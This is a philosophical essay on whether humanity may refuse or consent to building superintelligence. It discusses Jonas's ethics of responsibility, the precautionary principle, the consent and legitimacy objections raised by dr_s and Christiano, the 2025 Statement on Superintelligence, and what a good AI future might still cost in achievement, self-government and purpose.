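Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher who developed an ethics for gambles of this size, called it "the height of injustice" to mock alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly, in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books. People prophesy doom to prevent it, so if others listen and nothing terrible happens, the warning may be the reason. Even if others ignore the warning and nothing terrible happens, it may have been right about the danger.

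### Jonas's case for restraint

Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who emigrated in 1933 and later taught in New York. He set out his position in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), a lecture to scholars of religion in Los Angeles. He begins by claiming that all earlier ethics assumed that human action has a short reach. He quotes a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in which people plough the earth year after year without wearing it out. On this view, nature and the human condition stayed much the same whatever people did. Good conduct therefore meant treating one's neighbours well, and nobody held a well-meaning person responsible for remote effects.

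Jonas argues that modern technology has ended this. It can damage the whole biosphere. Its effects accumulate and often can't be undone, and each change creates a situation so new that past experience is little help. People with this much power have a duty to find out what it will do, but they can't fully meet that duty, because their ability to make things exceeds their ability to predict the consequences. Jonas treats this ignorance as a reason for restraint rather than an excuse, and he calls such restraint the second best thing to having wisdom.

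Jonas then argues that Immanuel Kant's familiar test of right action, to act only on principles that one could will as a universal law, can't deal with the new situation. He says one can will without contradiction that people now alive should be happy even if this means that nobody exists later. So he proposes a further imperative, addressed more to public policy than to private conduct, to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He notes that elected governments are badly placed to follow it, since the unborn have no lobby.

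In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, English translation 1984), Jonas develops this into guidance for decisions. The book's best-known idea is the "heuristics of fear", using fear to discover what matters. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes his explanation that "we know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." People who have no theory of what makes a life human may still recoil when they picture a future without it.

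Jonas recommends a deliberate fear, not panic. Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas contrasts this fear with the fear of violent death that Thomas Hobbes described, which overcomes people without any effort. Hardly anyone spontaneously fears for people who will live in 200 years, so we have to imagine what might happen to them and then let the thought affect us.

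When forecasts conflict, Jonas gives the bad one priority over the good one, for three reasons. First, evolution takes small steps, so its errors are survivable, whereas technology takes large leaps, which he thinks fail more often than they succeed. Second, he thinks technical developments gather momentum, so people who freely take the first step may be unable to stop later. Third, he thinks humanity as it stands is worth preserving, so a failed attempt to improve it would lose something of value.

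This leads to his central rule, that neither the existence nor the essence of humanity may ever "be made a stake in the hazards of action". By essence he means, roughly, what makes human beings recognisably human. The rule is a moral constraint that forbids betting humanity at all, whereas an expected-value calculation would allow the bet if the prize were large enough for the risk. If the two islands were two possible futures for the whole world, both teams would have broken the rule, and the northern team's success would not change that.

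Jonas's attempt to prove that humanity must continue is the weakest part of his theory. He argues that human beings are the only creatures we know of who can take responsibility, so their first responsibility is to keep responsibility in the world. He bases this on the claim that living things strive to go on living, which he takes to show that purpose is good in itself. *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, objects that nature makes good and evil acts equally possible, so we can't learn from it which to choose. That seems right, and Jonas himself admitted, as Dinneen points out, that at a crucial point he was exploiting people's spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views.

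The dissertation also points out an advantage of his approach. Which people will exist in the future depends on what we do now, so it is hard to explain how any of them could complain about choices without which they would never have been born. Jonas avoids this problem because the duty he describes is to keep humanity in existence, and it is not owed to any particular future person. His rule also doesn't depend on his metaphysics. Someone who believes that extinction would be far worse than the same number of deaths spread over a century, or that nobody is entitled to gamble with everyone's lives, already has a reason to accept a very similar rule.

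### Averting an evil and pursuing a good

Jonas allows some gambling with other people's interests, because nearly every act has uncertain effects on somebody and a complete ban would make action impossible. He even allows a statesman to stake everything a nation has, for example by going to war against an enemy who would otherwise destroy it. But he permits this only to avert the greatest evil, never to gain the greatest good. He concludes, in a German passage that Gabriel (2018) reproduces in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, that the great ventures of technology fall outside this permission, because people undertake them to keep improving on what they have, not to save what exists or to end something unbearable.

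His reason is that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. A nation that turns down a bet on paradise still has its ordinary life, and may get a safer chance later, whereas one that fails to resist extermination has nothing. The statesman can also tell those who lose by his gamble that he was trying to protect what was already theirs. Someone who bet people's lives on making them much happier would have to admit that those people could have done without the prize.

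It therefore matters which kind of gamble superintelligence is. Bostrom compares it to surgery, which makes it an attempt to avert an evil, since everyone alive is already going to die. That is a fair description for someone with a fatal illness. But Jonas's rule protects humanity, and ageing doesn't threaten humanity, which has grown to some eight billion people even though people have always aged and died. In the 1972 lecture he even doubted that abolishing death would be good for the species, because a world without death would have no room for children. People who find that doubt unconvincing can still accept that individual deaths and human extinction are different evils, and that preventing the deaths doesn't rescue humanity.

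The boundary is still less firm than Jonas suggests. If a pandemic or a nuclear war were about to wipe out humanity and only a superintelligence could stop it, building one would be a rescue by his own standard. His claim about the great ventures of technology describes why people usually undertake them, so it has to be checked against each project.

### Isn't refusing a gamble too?

Humanity could also die out because it refused to build something that would have saved it. Suppose that launching superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction but that success would remove every other extinction threat. If those other threats together carry a risk of 0.2% a year, the cumulative risk from refusing reaches 10% after about 53 years. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimates the risk from natural threats, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century. If those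 were the only other threats, the risk from refusing would take about 105,000 years to reach 10%.

So the strength of the objection depends on dangers that people create, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. These may well be large enough to matter. But people can reduce them in other ways, by dismantling warheads or controlling laboratories, and it would be odd to accept a 10% chance of extinction before trying these.

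Waiting also leaves more room to correct mistakes. People who wait can still launch later, with better knowledge, but no one can correct a failed launch. This is a strong argument for delay but a much weaker one for permanent refusal, which means living with all the other dangers and never using the knowledge gained by waiting.

The objection exposes an ambiguity in Jonas. His rule may set the goal of making humanity's survival as likely as possible, in which case launching is a duty whenever refusing is even slightly riskier. Or it may be a constraint that forbids people to create a danger to humanity even to remove a somewhat greater one. His wording suggests a constraint, but his argument that humanity ought to exist suggests a goal. A pure constraint is hard to believe in extreme cases. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone next year, hardly anyone would forbid a deflection attempt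 that had a 10% chance of killing everyone sooner. The rule is absurd in such cases unless his permission to risk everything to avert the greatest evil applies to humanity as well as to nations.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Jonas never used the term "precautionary principle", but Dinneen reports that scholars generally credit him with its theoretical foundation. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weaker version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions prohibit an activity until its promoters have shown that it is safe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI's threat to human existence, as one basis for an international duty to regulate AI.

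The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning a new drug may kill patients whom it would have cured. Closing nuclear power stations may mean burning more coal, which also kills people. If a possible serious harm is enough to prohibit something, that rule prohibits the ban as well as the drug. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they focus on dangers that come easily to mind, dislike losses more than missed gains, and trust nature too much.

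This is a very good objection to the slogan "better safe than sorry", which gives no help when every course is unsafe. It is much weaker against Jonas, because he ranks harms. A ban on superintelligence might mean tens of millions of deaths a year, but if building it could end humanity and banning it could not, his rule clearly favours the ban. Sunstein himself takes a similar view of cases where regulators can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe. He thinks it can make sense to rule out the worst case, provided they consider the losses this would cause.

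In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when that makes sense. He adapted John Rawls's conditions for using the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and find the worst outcome of the other options unacceptable. The threats must also be realistic.

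Superintelligence probably meets most of these conditions. Nobody has reliable probabilities for it, and extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy 30-year-old might care little about living to 1,000, but someone with months to live cares a great deal about a cure, and for that person the safe option doesn't guarantee even another year. Jonas's remark that people can live without the greatest good is literally false of anyone whose life depends on it. Refusal can still be justified, but those who refuse on these grounds have to admit that they are asking some people to give up a chance of survival for the safety of the rest.

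### How small a risk is too small to count?

In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) finds Jonas's position much more radical than the precautionary principle. Precautionary measures are provisional, and lawmakers adjust them as the science improves. Jonas thinks the uncertainty will never go away and that the mere possibility of the worst case is reason enough for caution.

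Taken literally, this would rule out almost everything. A new vaccine could, through some chain of events, lead to human extinction, and so could the decision not to make it. Treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't help, because any probability above zero would then give an infinite expected loss, and a one-in-a-billion risk would count the same as a coin flip. Comparing the probabilities of extinction first, and considering everything else only to break ties, avoids that result, but it would oblige people to give up every other good thing in life for the tiniest reduction in risk.

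The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced this problem in practice. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote in his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956) that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. This standard is even stricter than Jonas's permission for the statesman. Yet the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959, after interviewing Compton, that the physicists had agreed to go on if the chance was below about three in a million, and that they had calculated it to be slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, insisted that such a fire had never been a real possibility.

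If Buck's figure is right, the physicists accepted up to about 7,000 expected deaths among the some 2.3 billion people then alive, not counting everyone who would never have been born. If Bethe is right, they accepted none. The atmosphere did not burn in July 1945, but that was almost certain to be the outcome either way, so it is almost no evidence of who was right. The physicists can say in their defence that they took the possibility seriously and did the calculations before the test.

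Some cut-off therefore seems unavoidable, and any cut-off will look arbitrary. It can't apply to each act separately, because small risks add up. A million independent acts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, would together have about a 63% chance of doing so. A more workable version of Jonas's rule would cover whole courses of action and count only dangers with some evidence or plausible mechanism behind them. This gives up his claim that mere possibility is enough. It would still rule out taking a 10% or even a 1% chance with everyone's life, because we can be sure those risks aren't negligible without knowing exactly where to draw the line.

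### When there is no gamble

Now suppose that the microbe cannot mutate and both teams know it. Jonas's ban on betting humanity no longer applies, because nobody is betting anything. The same would be true of a superintelligence that everyone knew to be safe. Jonas's rule can justify calling a gamble wrong even though it succeeded, but it can't by itself justify turning down a success that was certain from the start.

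The exception is a success that would damage humanity's essence, which Jonas's rule protects as well as its existence. In the 1972 lecture, Jonas considers drugs and brain implants that would make people calmer or more content. He objects that such methods bypass the human way of dealing with human problems and so take away some of people's dignity, even if they consent and there are no harmful side effects. That objection would still apply if the result were certain. But it needs a defensible account of what people would lose, and that account can't rest on fear of the unknown when the outcome is known.

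## May a few people build it for everyone without asking?

If everyone knows that a machine will work, its builders aren't gambling with anyone's life, but people can still complain that nobody asked them. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* (2023), an essay by the LessWrong writer dr_s, illustrates this complaint with a stranger who grabs a short-sighted person in a dark alley, drugs them and corrects their eyesight with a laser. Even if the operation goes perfectly, dr_s thinks the stranger has harmed the patient by taking away their ability to choose.

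How well the patient sees afterwards determines whether they benefited, but not whether the stranger had permission to operate, which depends on what the patient agreed to beforehand. A patient who agreed to the operation and came out with worse eyesight may have been unlucky, but can't complain that they weren't asked.

It is less clear why operating without permission is wrong. If losing a choice is simply a harm, as dr_s suggests, then better eyesight could outweigh it, and a patient who was better off overall would have little left to object to. But there may be a moral constraint against operating on people without their permission. The case for refusing a technology that would leave everyone better off, even after counting the value they place on choosing, has to rely on that constraint.

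The team's machine would end most disease and run public affairs better than people have. If the machine is safe, patients could decline its medicine, but nobody can decline a government in that way, least of all one that governs everywhere. So the objection to acting without asking is much stronger against the team's plans for public affairs than against its plans for medicine.

The surgery example also involves the patient's body, over which the patient has almost complete authority. Nobody has that kind of authority over the world they share with others. A railway can change a town beyond recognition without wronging everyone who liked the town as it was. But a risk of death threatens people's bodies, so the need for their permission is far clearer with a dangerous machine than with a safe one.

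### Is deploying an aligned superintelligence an act of aggression?

dr_s argues that most people could reasonably see the deployment of a powerful AGI as an attack on them, even if it were aligned, because they may not share its makers' aims. The makers might be an authoritarian state, a company with badly designed rules centred on its profits, or an ideologue. They might also be well-meaning people with blind spots. In the luckiest case, someone would find rules that suited everyone well enough to make up for having imposed them. dr_s suspects that this would also be one of the hardest systems to build, because obedience to one ruler is simpler to specify than fairness to billions of people.

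The system's builders would gain power, and their values would gain an enormous advantage over everyone else's. Pope Leo XIV has made a related objection to a morality set by a few. In the comments, dr_s asks what the United States would do if it knew China was about to deploy an AGI aligned with the Communist Party's values. Americans might expect to live comfortably under such a system and still regard it as conquest. dr_s expects threatened states to attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

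That last point is a reason to refuse only if war would follow. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that arrangements for coordinating a society work only while people accept them as legitimate, and that people resist or withdraw when someone bypasses public deliberation. This is another practical reason to consult people. But if the outcome would be good, it would include neither war nor a breakdown of cooperation, so the remaining objection is that a few people made a decision that was not theirs to make.

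One commenter thought dr_s was blaming the wrong people. The commenter argued that the Wright brothers did not bomb anyone, and that the aggressor would be whoever sent out an army of robots to enforce the system's values. This is a good defence of a company that builds a system and sells its services to willing customers, but not of the team in the test case, which intends its machine to run public affairs.

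Even if the team's machine would govern better, that alone wouldn't give anyone the right to put it in charge. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that knowing best what to do gives someone the right to be in charge. A nutritionist may know what a family should eat for dinner, but has no right to make them eat it.

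### Was industrialisation aggression too?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the basic argument would also apply to industrialisation, or to any technology that changes the world. People built steam engines, for example, without asking everyone else. Christiano thinks technological progress is one of the main reasons living conditions have improved, and he values a society in which people may build and sell what they like within the law. He allowed that industrialisation might in some sense be an act of aggression, but thought that trying to stop it might have done more harm than good.

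He also doubted that one group's values would win. Google might build an AGI that does only what Google wants, but another company could sell one that does what its customers want, and people would buy that one. He thought it safer to make sure someone builds the good product than to try to stop everyone from building a bad one.

Christiano's own account is narrower. He suggested that building AI is aggressive to the extent that other people have good reasons not to build it themselves. Suppose one country automates its army, but its neighbours have good reason not to, because an automated army might carry out a coup. The neighbours must then either accept that risk or become unable to defend themselves. Without the requirement that others have good reasons to hold back, any country could treat its neighbour's inventions as an excuse for a preventive war.

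dr_s conceded a good deal in reply. The essay was mainly about an AGI that takes over very quickly, and the situation might be less dramatic if progress were slower. But dr_s thought that AGI would still differ from earlier technology in one respect. An army with rifles depends on its soldiers' morale and can mutiny, just as one with spears could. An army of aligned AGIs would carry out its owner's wishes perfectly and could never mutiny.

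I find Christiano's objection decisive against the broad claim that changing people's lives without asking is aggression, but dr_s's answer rescues a narrower one.

People who had never agreed to industrialisation could still bargain over how it went, because factory owners needed workers, who could strike, and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers, who could rebel or vote them out. If AGI let its owners do without everyone else's cooperation, people would lose that bargaining power, and it would matter much more whether anyone had asked them at the start.

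### Would unanimous consent forbid all change?

dr_s imagines a builder who is about to deploy an aligned AGI by pressing a red button. All eight billion people file past, hear what the button does and receive a gun, with which they can stop the builder and suffer no punishment. dr_s guesses that the builder would be dead before the hundredth person.

That would be more likely than not if only about 0.7% of people were willing to shoot. But the full test is much harder to pass than the guess makes it seem. If each person had a one-in-a-billion chance of shooting, the builder would have about one chance in 3,000 of surviving all eight billion. Hardly any vaccine, dam or change in the law would pass a test like this, so failing it is very little evidence about AGI in particular. dr_s accepts that nobody can hold a worldwide referendum on every invention.

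A rule of unanimous consent would also favour whatever already exists. If one objector can stop a cure, everyone who wanted it has to live with a decision they did not consent to. Since people disagree, somebody will end up with a future they rejected whether or not the team builds the machine.

The rule is more plausible if it covers only grave risks. Even then it needs exceptions, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. One defence of driving is that most people impose such risks and benefit from the freedom to do so, under traffic laws they can help change. A company that risks everyone's lives can't offer that defence, because other people can't impose a comparable risk in return. Rost mentions researchers who go further and hold that nobody may develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent. If that means the consent of every person,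 it amounts to a permanent ban.

### What could stand in for everyone's consent?

Doctors operate on an unconscious, bleeding patient without asking because the patient would surely agree. This is hypothetical consent, and it justifies the operation because the patient can't answer. Most people the team's machine would affect can answer, and some of them would say no. Once someone has refused, the team can't appeal to what a more reasonable version of that person would have agreed to. For babies and future generations, though, hypothetical consent is the only kind available, whether the team builds the machine or not.

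Democratic authorisation is a better substitute. Parliaments regularly approve things that some citizens oppose, including roads on which people will certainly die. The losing side had a vote and can try to reverse the decision later. But a vote in the United States would leave out about 96% of the people a superintelligence would affect, and a later parliament might not be able to reverse the result.

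Some theories of legitimate authority don't require consent, but Rost argues that they face a problem here too. On one theory, a government, like a trustee, may act for people who never chose it, as long as it serves their interests and they can remove it. On another, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, which they can judge from its record without following its reasoning. Both theories require that people can check on whoever governs them, and Rost doubts that humans could check on something vastly more intelligent. So even a worldwide vote for government by machine might authorise only the start of its rule, if voters could not tell afterwards whether to keep it.

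Compensating people for a loss is not the same as getting their permission. Someone who takes a car without asking and leaves twice its price has still stolen it. Governments take land for railways and pay the owners whether or not they agree, but they do so under laws that also bind the government, and no private company may do the same on its own authority. Money also means little to someone who objects to being governed by a machine.

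The payments also might not continue. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a tax on capital that would give everyone a basic income from AI's profits. In *The benevolence of the butcher*, a sequel to the aggression essay, dr_s recalls Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. If machines did all the work, their owners would no longer need workers or customers, and everyone else's income would depend on the owners' kindness.

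dr_s's alternative is to give everyone a share of control instead of a share of the profits. Each person might hold a piece of a cryptographic key that the AI needs before it can accept an order. No single person should be able to bring the country to a halt, but thousands or millions acting together should be able to withhold their pieces. dr_s doesn't know how to make this work, and doubts that it could extend beyond one country. Still, it has an advantage over a single vote, because people could withdraw their consent after seeing what the AI did.

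### How many objectors should be enough?

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal rule for deciding how many objectors are enough to block an option. The rule is meant for questions such as which answers a chatbot may give or which medical treatments a review board should allow, but one can also apply it to building a superintelligence. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The rule then identifies the options that have society's consent, which may be all of them or none, and leaves the choice among them for later.

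An option needs sufficient support, which in their preferred version means that at least half of the people find it acceptable. Minorities also get protection. A group that agrees in disliking an option can block it, and the group can be smaller if the option is closer to the bottom of its members' rankings. Let *s* be the number of people in the group, *a* the number of people in the whole society who find the option acceptable, and *b* the share of all the options that everyone in the group prefers to it. The group blocks the option if

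*s*/*a* > 1 − *b*,

provided that nobody in the group finds the option acceptable.

Suppose 100 people can either build a superintelligence or never build one. Everyone who doesn't object to building finds it acceptable. The objectors prefer never building, which is one of the two options, so *b* is 1/2. If 34 people object, *s*/*a* is 34/66, or about 0.52, which is more than *b*, so they block it. If 33 people object, *s*/*a* is 33/67, or about 0.49, and building has society's consent.

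The result depends on the list of options. Suppose the 100 people can build now, build in ten years, build in 50 years or never build. The objectors would most like never to build, and otherwise to build as late as possible, so they prefer the other three options to building now. *b* is then 3/4, and 21 objectors are enough to block building now, since 21/79 is about 0.27. But they prefer only never building to building in 50 years, so blocking that takes 43 objectors, even if they are just as opposed to it in principle. Whoever writes the list can therefore make building easier or harder to block.

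Sometimes no option passes. If 60 people accept only building the machine and 40 accept only never building it, each side can block the other's choice. One of the two will still happen, so society needs a default, and the rule doesn't supply one. People who think the burden of proof lies with the builders will choose not building, but someone with cancer may disagree.

Dong and colleagues add the condition that if at least one option is acceptable to everyone, only such options can pass. So if everyone accepted a narrow medical tool, a single objector could rule out superintelligence. That seems too strict if superintelligence would save many more lives, although it does push builders to look for an option everyone accepts.

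Protecting minorities makes a practical difference. The researchers applied several rules to 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question. In 50 of the cases, a simple majority rule approved at least one answer that a minority could have blocked under a basic version of the protection. The stakes were far lower than with superintelligence. The researchers also assume that people report their views honestly, but people might answer strategically if doing so could stop a project they feared.

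Still, this rule can override the objections of 33 people out of 100, and those people have not consented. The procedure is fair, but someone who believes in a strict constraint against imposing a technology on anyone will want more than that.

### Can a large enough good override the lack of consent?

Threshold deontologists can accept such a constraint and still think the team may go ahead. If breaking a constraint is ever permissible, it presumably is when doing so would prevent up to 62 million deaths a year (Bostrom's figure). dr_s, who writes "I am no deontologist", also allows that building AGI might be a necessary evil if the risk of extinction were small enough and the benefits spectacular enough, but doubts that the real odds are that good.

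But even if a good is large enough to pass the threshold, and so might justify overriding a refusal, it does not excuse anyone from asking first when they have time. Maria could take her neighbour's car without asking to save a bleeding child because he was out. If he had been at home, she should have knocked, even if she would have been right to take the car after he refused. AI companies have announced their plans years in advance, so they can hardly claim they had no time to consult anyone.

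It also matters who gets the benefit. Doctors let a competent adult refuse an operation that would save their life, so a benefit to the objectors themselves, however large, seems not to override their refusal. A benefit to other people might. If a safe machine only produces medicine, an objector only has to live in a world where others take it, which is a small burden compared with millions of lives. An objector to permanent government by machine has to live under that government, and the benefit to others may be only that public services run better. The benefit could easily meet the threshold in the first case but not in the second.

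If the machine might kill everyone, the people the team hopes to save are also the people it would put at risk. A threshold deontologist could still allow a very small risk for a very large benefit, but would have to explain why the team should decide how small the risk must be.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In their statement, they asked governments not to lift the prohibition before there was both broad scientific consensus that developers would proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised and published the statement, complained in its press release that companies were pursuing the technology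 without broad public consent.

The signatories agree on little else. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mike Mullen, former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, signed, as did the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Rost puts the total at more than 133,000 signatures.

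The safety condition makes the refusal contingent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The condition about public support would still apply to a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. It is therefore a principled reason for refusal, though one that lapses if the public agrees. Since both conditions could be met, the refusal could be lifted.

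However, the signatories say only that governments should not lift the prohibition before both conditions hold, not that they must lift it afterwards. Someone who thinks building superintelligence would be wrong even with public support can therefore sign without contradiction. The Statement also leaves open what counts as strong support and whose support counts. A company might be satisfied with a bare majority in one rich country, but people elsewhere who had to live with the result hardly would be.

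Polls suggest that the public has not given its support so far. In the organisers' own polling, reported by the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. In March 2026 a coalition repeated both conditions in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) cited a survey in which Americans preferred human control to fast development by eight to one.

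These figures are useful evidence against the claim that the public has already agreed. They are much weaker evidence that people would refuse a safe superintelligence. Someone who wants to wait for proof of safety may welcome the machine once there is proof, and someone who prefers control to speed may still want a machine that offers both. To find out whether the public objects on principle, a pollster would have to ask people whether they would want the machine if it were safe.

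*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt development, possibly for decades, until it can proceed safely. The treaty does not make public support a separate condition for ending the halt. An executive council would govern it, with the United States and China as the first members because they have the most power over AI. This may well be realistic, but it could mean that a few governments decide for everyone instead of a few companies.

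The campaigner Andrea Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that on 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States. National bans like these would also bind people who never agreed to them, though on a smaller scale. But legislators answer to voters and can repeal a mistaken ban, whereas a company that deploys a superintelligence may not be able to take it back.

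## Could a good outcome still cost something that matters?

People might still lose something that health and good government can't replace, even if the team's machine is certain to work, everyone has agreed to it, and no rival is rushing the team. The usual candidates are achievement, self-government, being needed, and a readiness to accept what life gives.

### Machines that live our lives for us

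The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a tank in which electrodes would give people any experiences they chose. Someone floating in it could seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing that none of it was happening. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, and for good reasons. People want to write the novel, not only feel that they are writing it. They want to be brave or kind, and a person who has spent years in a tank is neither. They also want contact with a world that people did not make.

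The team's future differs from Nozick's experience machine because its cures are real and nobody floats in a tank. But the example still shows that a life can feel perfect and lack something. In 1989 Nozick added the case of a man who is happy with his art, his marriage and his children, and never discovers that the critics are pretending, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Hardly anyone would want such a life for their own child. So even if the team showed that everyone in its future would be content, that wouldn't prove that nothing was missing.

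Nozick also described a "result machine", which is closer to what the team is building. It produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. The novel would exist, but the user would not have written it. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about these machines. A machine that runs public affairs is a result machine for politics. It might pass the laws that citizens would have reached after years of argument, or better ones, but the citizens would not have governed themselves. Nozick was not discussing self-government, but anyone who shares his concern about the novel has some reason to be concerned about the laws too.

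The strength of that reason depends on what people want to do for themselves. People don't mind that a pump fetches their water. Most citizens already leave nearly all the work of government to others, and many never vote. But they keep the power to vote out a government they dislike, and someone who has never used that power can still mind losing it. People would probably miss having the final say on public decisions more than the daily work of making them.

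### Being needed

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would live for if superintelligence arrived safely and they used it well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he considers most earlier utopias shallow because their inhabitants still have problems and just handle them better. For example, people fall ill, but everyone gets good free health care. Bostrom is interested in a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort.

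A world where machines outperformed people would leave more room for achievement than for being needed. A marathon runner is proud of finishing even though a bus would have been quicker, so people could go on climbing mountains and learning the violin after machines did both better. But a nurse on the night shift is proud partly because her patients would have been worse off without her. If a machine would have looked after them better, that is no longer true, however much she practices. The hospital could ban the machine to give her back her purpose, but then her patients would get worse care.

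People would still need each other wherever someone wants a particular person. A child may want her father to read the bedtime story even if a machine reads it better, and nobody can have a substitute attend a friend's funeral for them. Bostrom expects human nature to become fully malleable, so perhaps a drug could stop the nurse from minding that nobody needs her. The drug would cure her distress without making her useful, just as the deceived husband's happiness doesn't make his marriage good.

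The objection about purpose is much weaker against the team's machine in the test case than against a superintelligence that would do everything better than people can. The team's machine ends most disease and governs, but people still raise children, teach, build houses and play music.

### Accepting what is given

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) worries more about the attitude with which people build than about the world they might produce. He discusses genetic enhancement, the use of genetic technology to improve healthy people, and supposes that it is safe and available to everyone. He rejects the familiar objection that designed children would not be free, because no child chooses its own genes. He also rejects the equally familiar objection that enhanced athletes would have an unfair advantage, since some athletes have always had better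 genes than others.

Sandel is still troubled by a "drive to mastery", the wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. He thinks it makes people forget that their talents are gifts, not wholly their own doing. Parents are especially well placed to learn this, because they can't choose their children as they choose their friends. Sandel says parenthood teaches what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden".

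Part of Sandel's case is about consequences. If athletes could choose their bodies, a coach might blame a basketball player for being too short. Solidarity might also weaken. Healthy people help to pay for the sick through insurance because they don't know who will fall ill. If genetic tests showed that they would stay healthy, they would leave the pool. Similarly, Sandel thinks that successful people have reason to share what they earn because their talents are a matter of luck, and that they would forget this more easily if somebody had designed those talents. He may be right, but a society with less solidarity is a worse outcome, so refusing enhancement for this reason would be contingent refusal.

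His main objection, though, is less to the perfection people seek than to the disposition that seeking it expresses. That objection could hold even if everything went well. Parents who treat a child as a product may be doing something wrong even if the child has a happy life.

Sandel's objection to wanting too much control is harder to apply to the team's machine. He thinks medicine honours nature, so he does not object to curing disease. Citizens who hand their public affairs to a machine are giving up control, so it seems strange to accuse them of wanting too much of it. The accusation fits builders who want to redesign human beings or keep the machine under their own command.

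Sandel served on the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush and was chaired by the physician and philosopher Leon Kass. Kass opened his New Atlantis essay *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* with a toast to biomedical science, then warned against its promises of a "better-than-human future". In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the council took up Sandel's idea of giftedness but found it insufficient as a guide, because nature's gifts include malaria and smallpox, and people also need to know which gifts are worth keeping. Jonas's appeal to humanity's "essence" likewise needs an account of what is worth keeping.

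The council's most developed example, ageing, is also the most specific account here of what a healthier world might lack. Its members suggest that people commit to things partly because they know their time is short. People who stayed in their prime for a century or two might put off important things, including having children, and the old might never make room for the young. Some members doubted the connection between mortality and wanting children, and the council presents all of these claims as possibilities.

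Guy Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, argues that people who forbid a technology to protect the unbidden are also trying to control the future, which is a form of the mastery Sandel criticizes. He also suspects them of protecting only the kinds of chance they are used to. Nobody proposes that couples should marry by lottery, or that contraception should be compulsory but fail at random, although either would bring far more of the unbidden into family life.

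Kahane's first point is clever but not very damaging. A nature reserve's rules control visitors without making the animals less wild. People can likewise restrain themselves for the sake of something they don't control. The point about lotteries is better. If nobody wants more chance in life than there is now, defenders of chance should explain why the present amount is right.

### Is it only attachment to the familiar?

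In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much of the opposition to human enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Among those with reliable service, 60% chose to keep it and about 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with unreliable service, 58% chose to keep it and only about 6% wanted to pay more for reliable service.

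The same bias may affect how people respond to Nozick's tank. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave it for their real lives. About half preferred to stay. Some of people's reluctance to plug in may therefore be reluctance to give up the life they already have.

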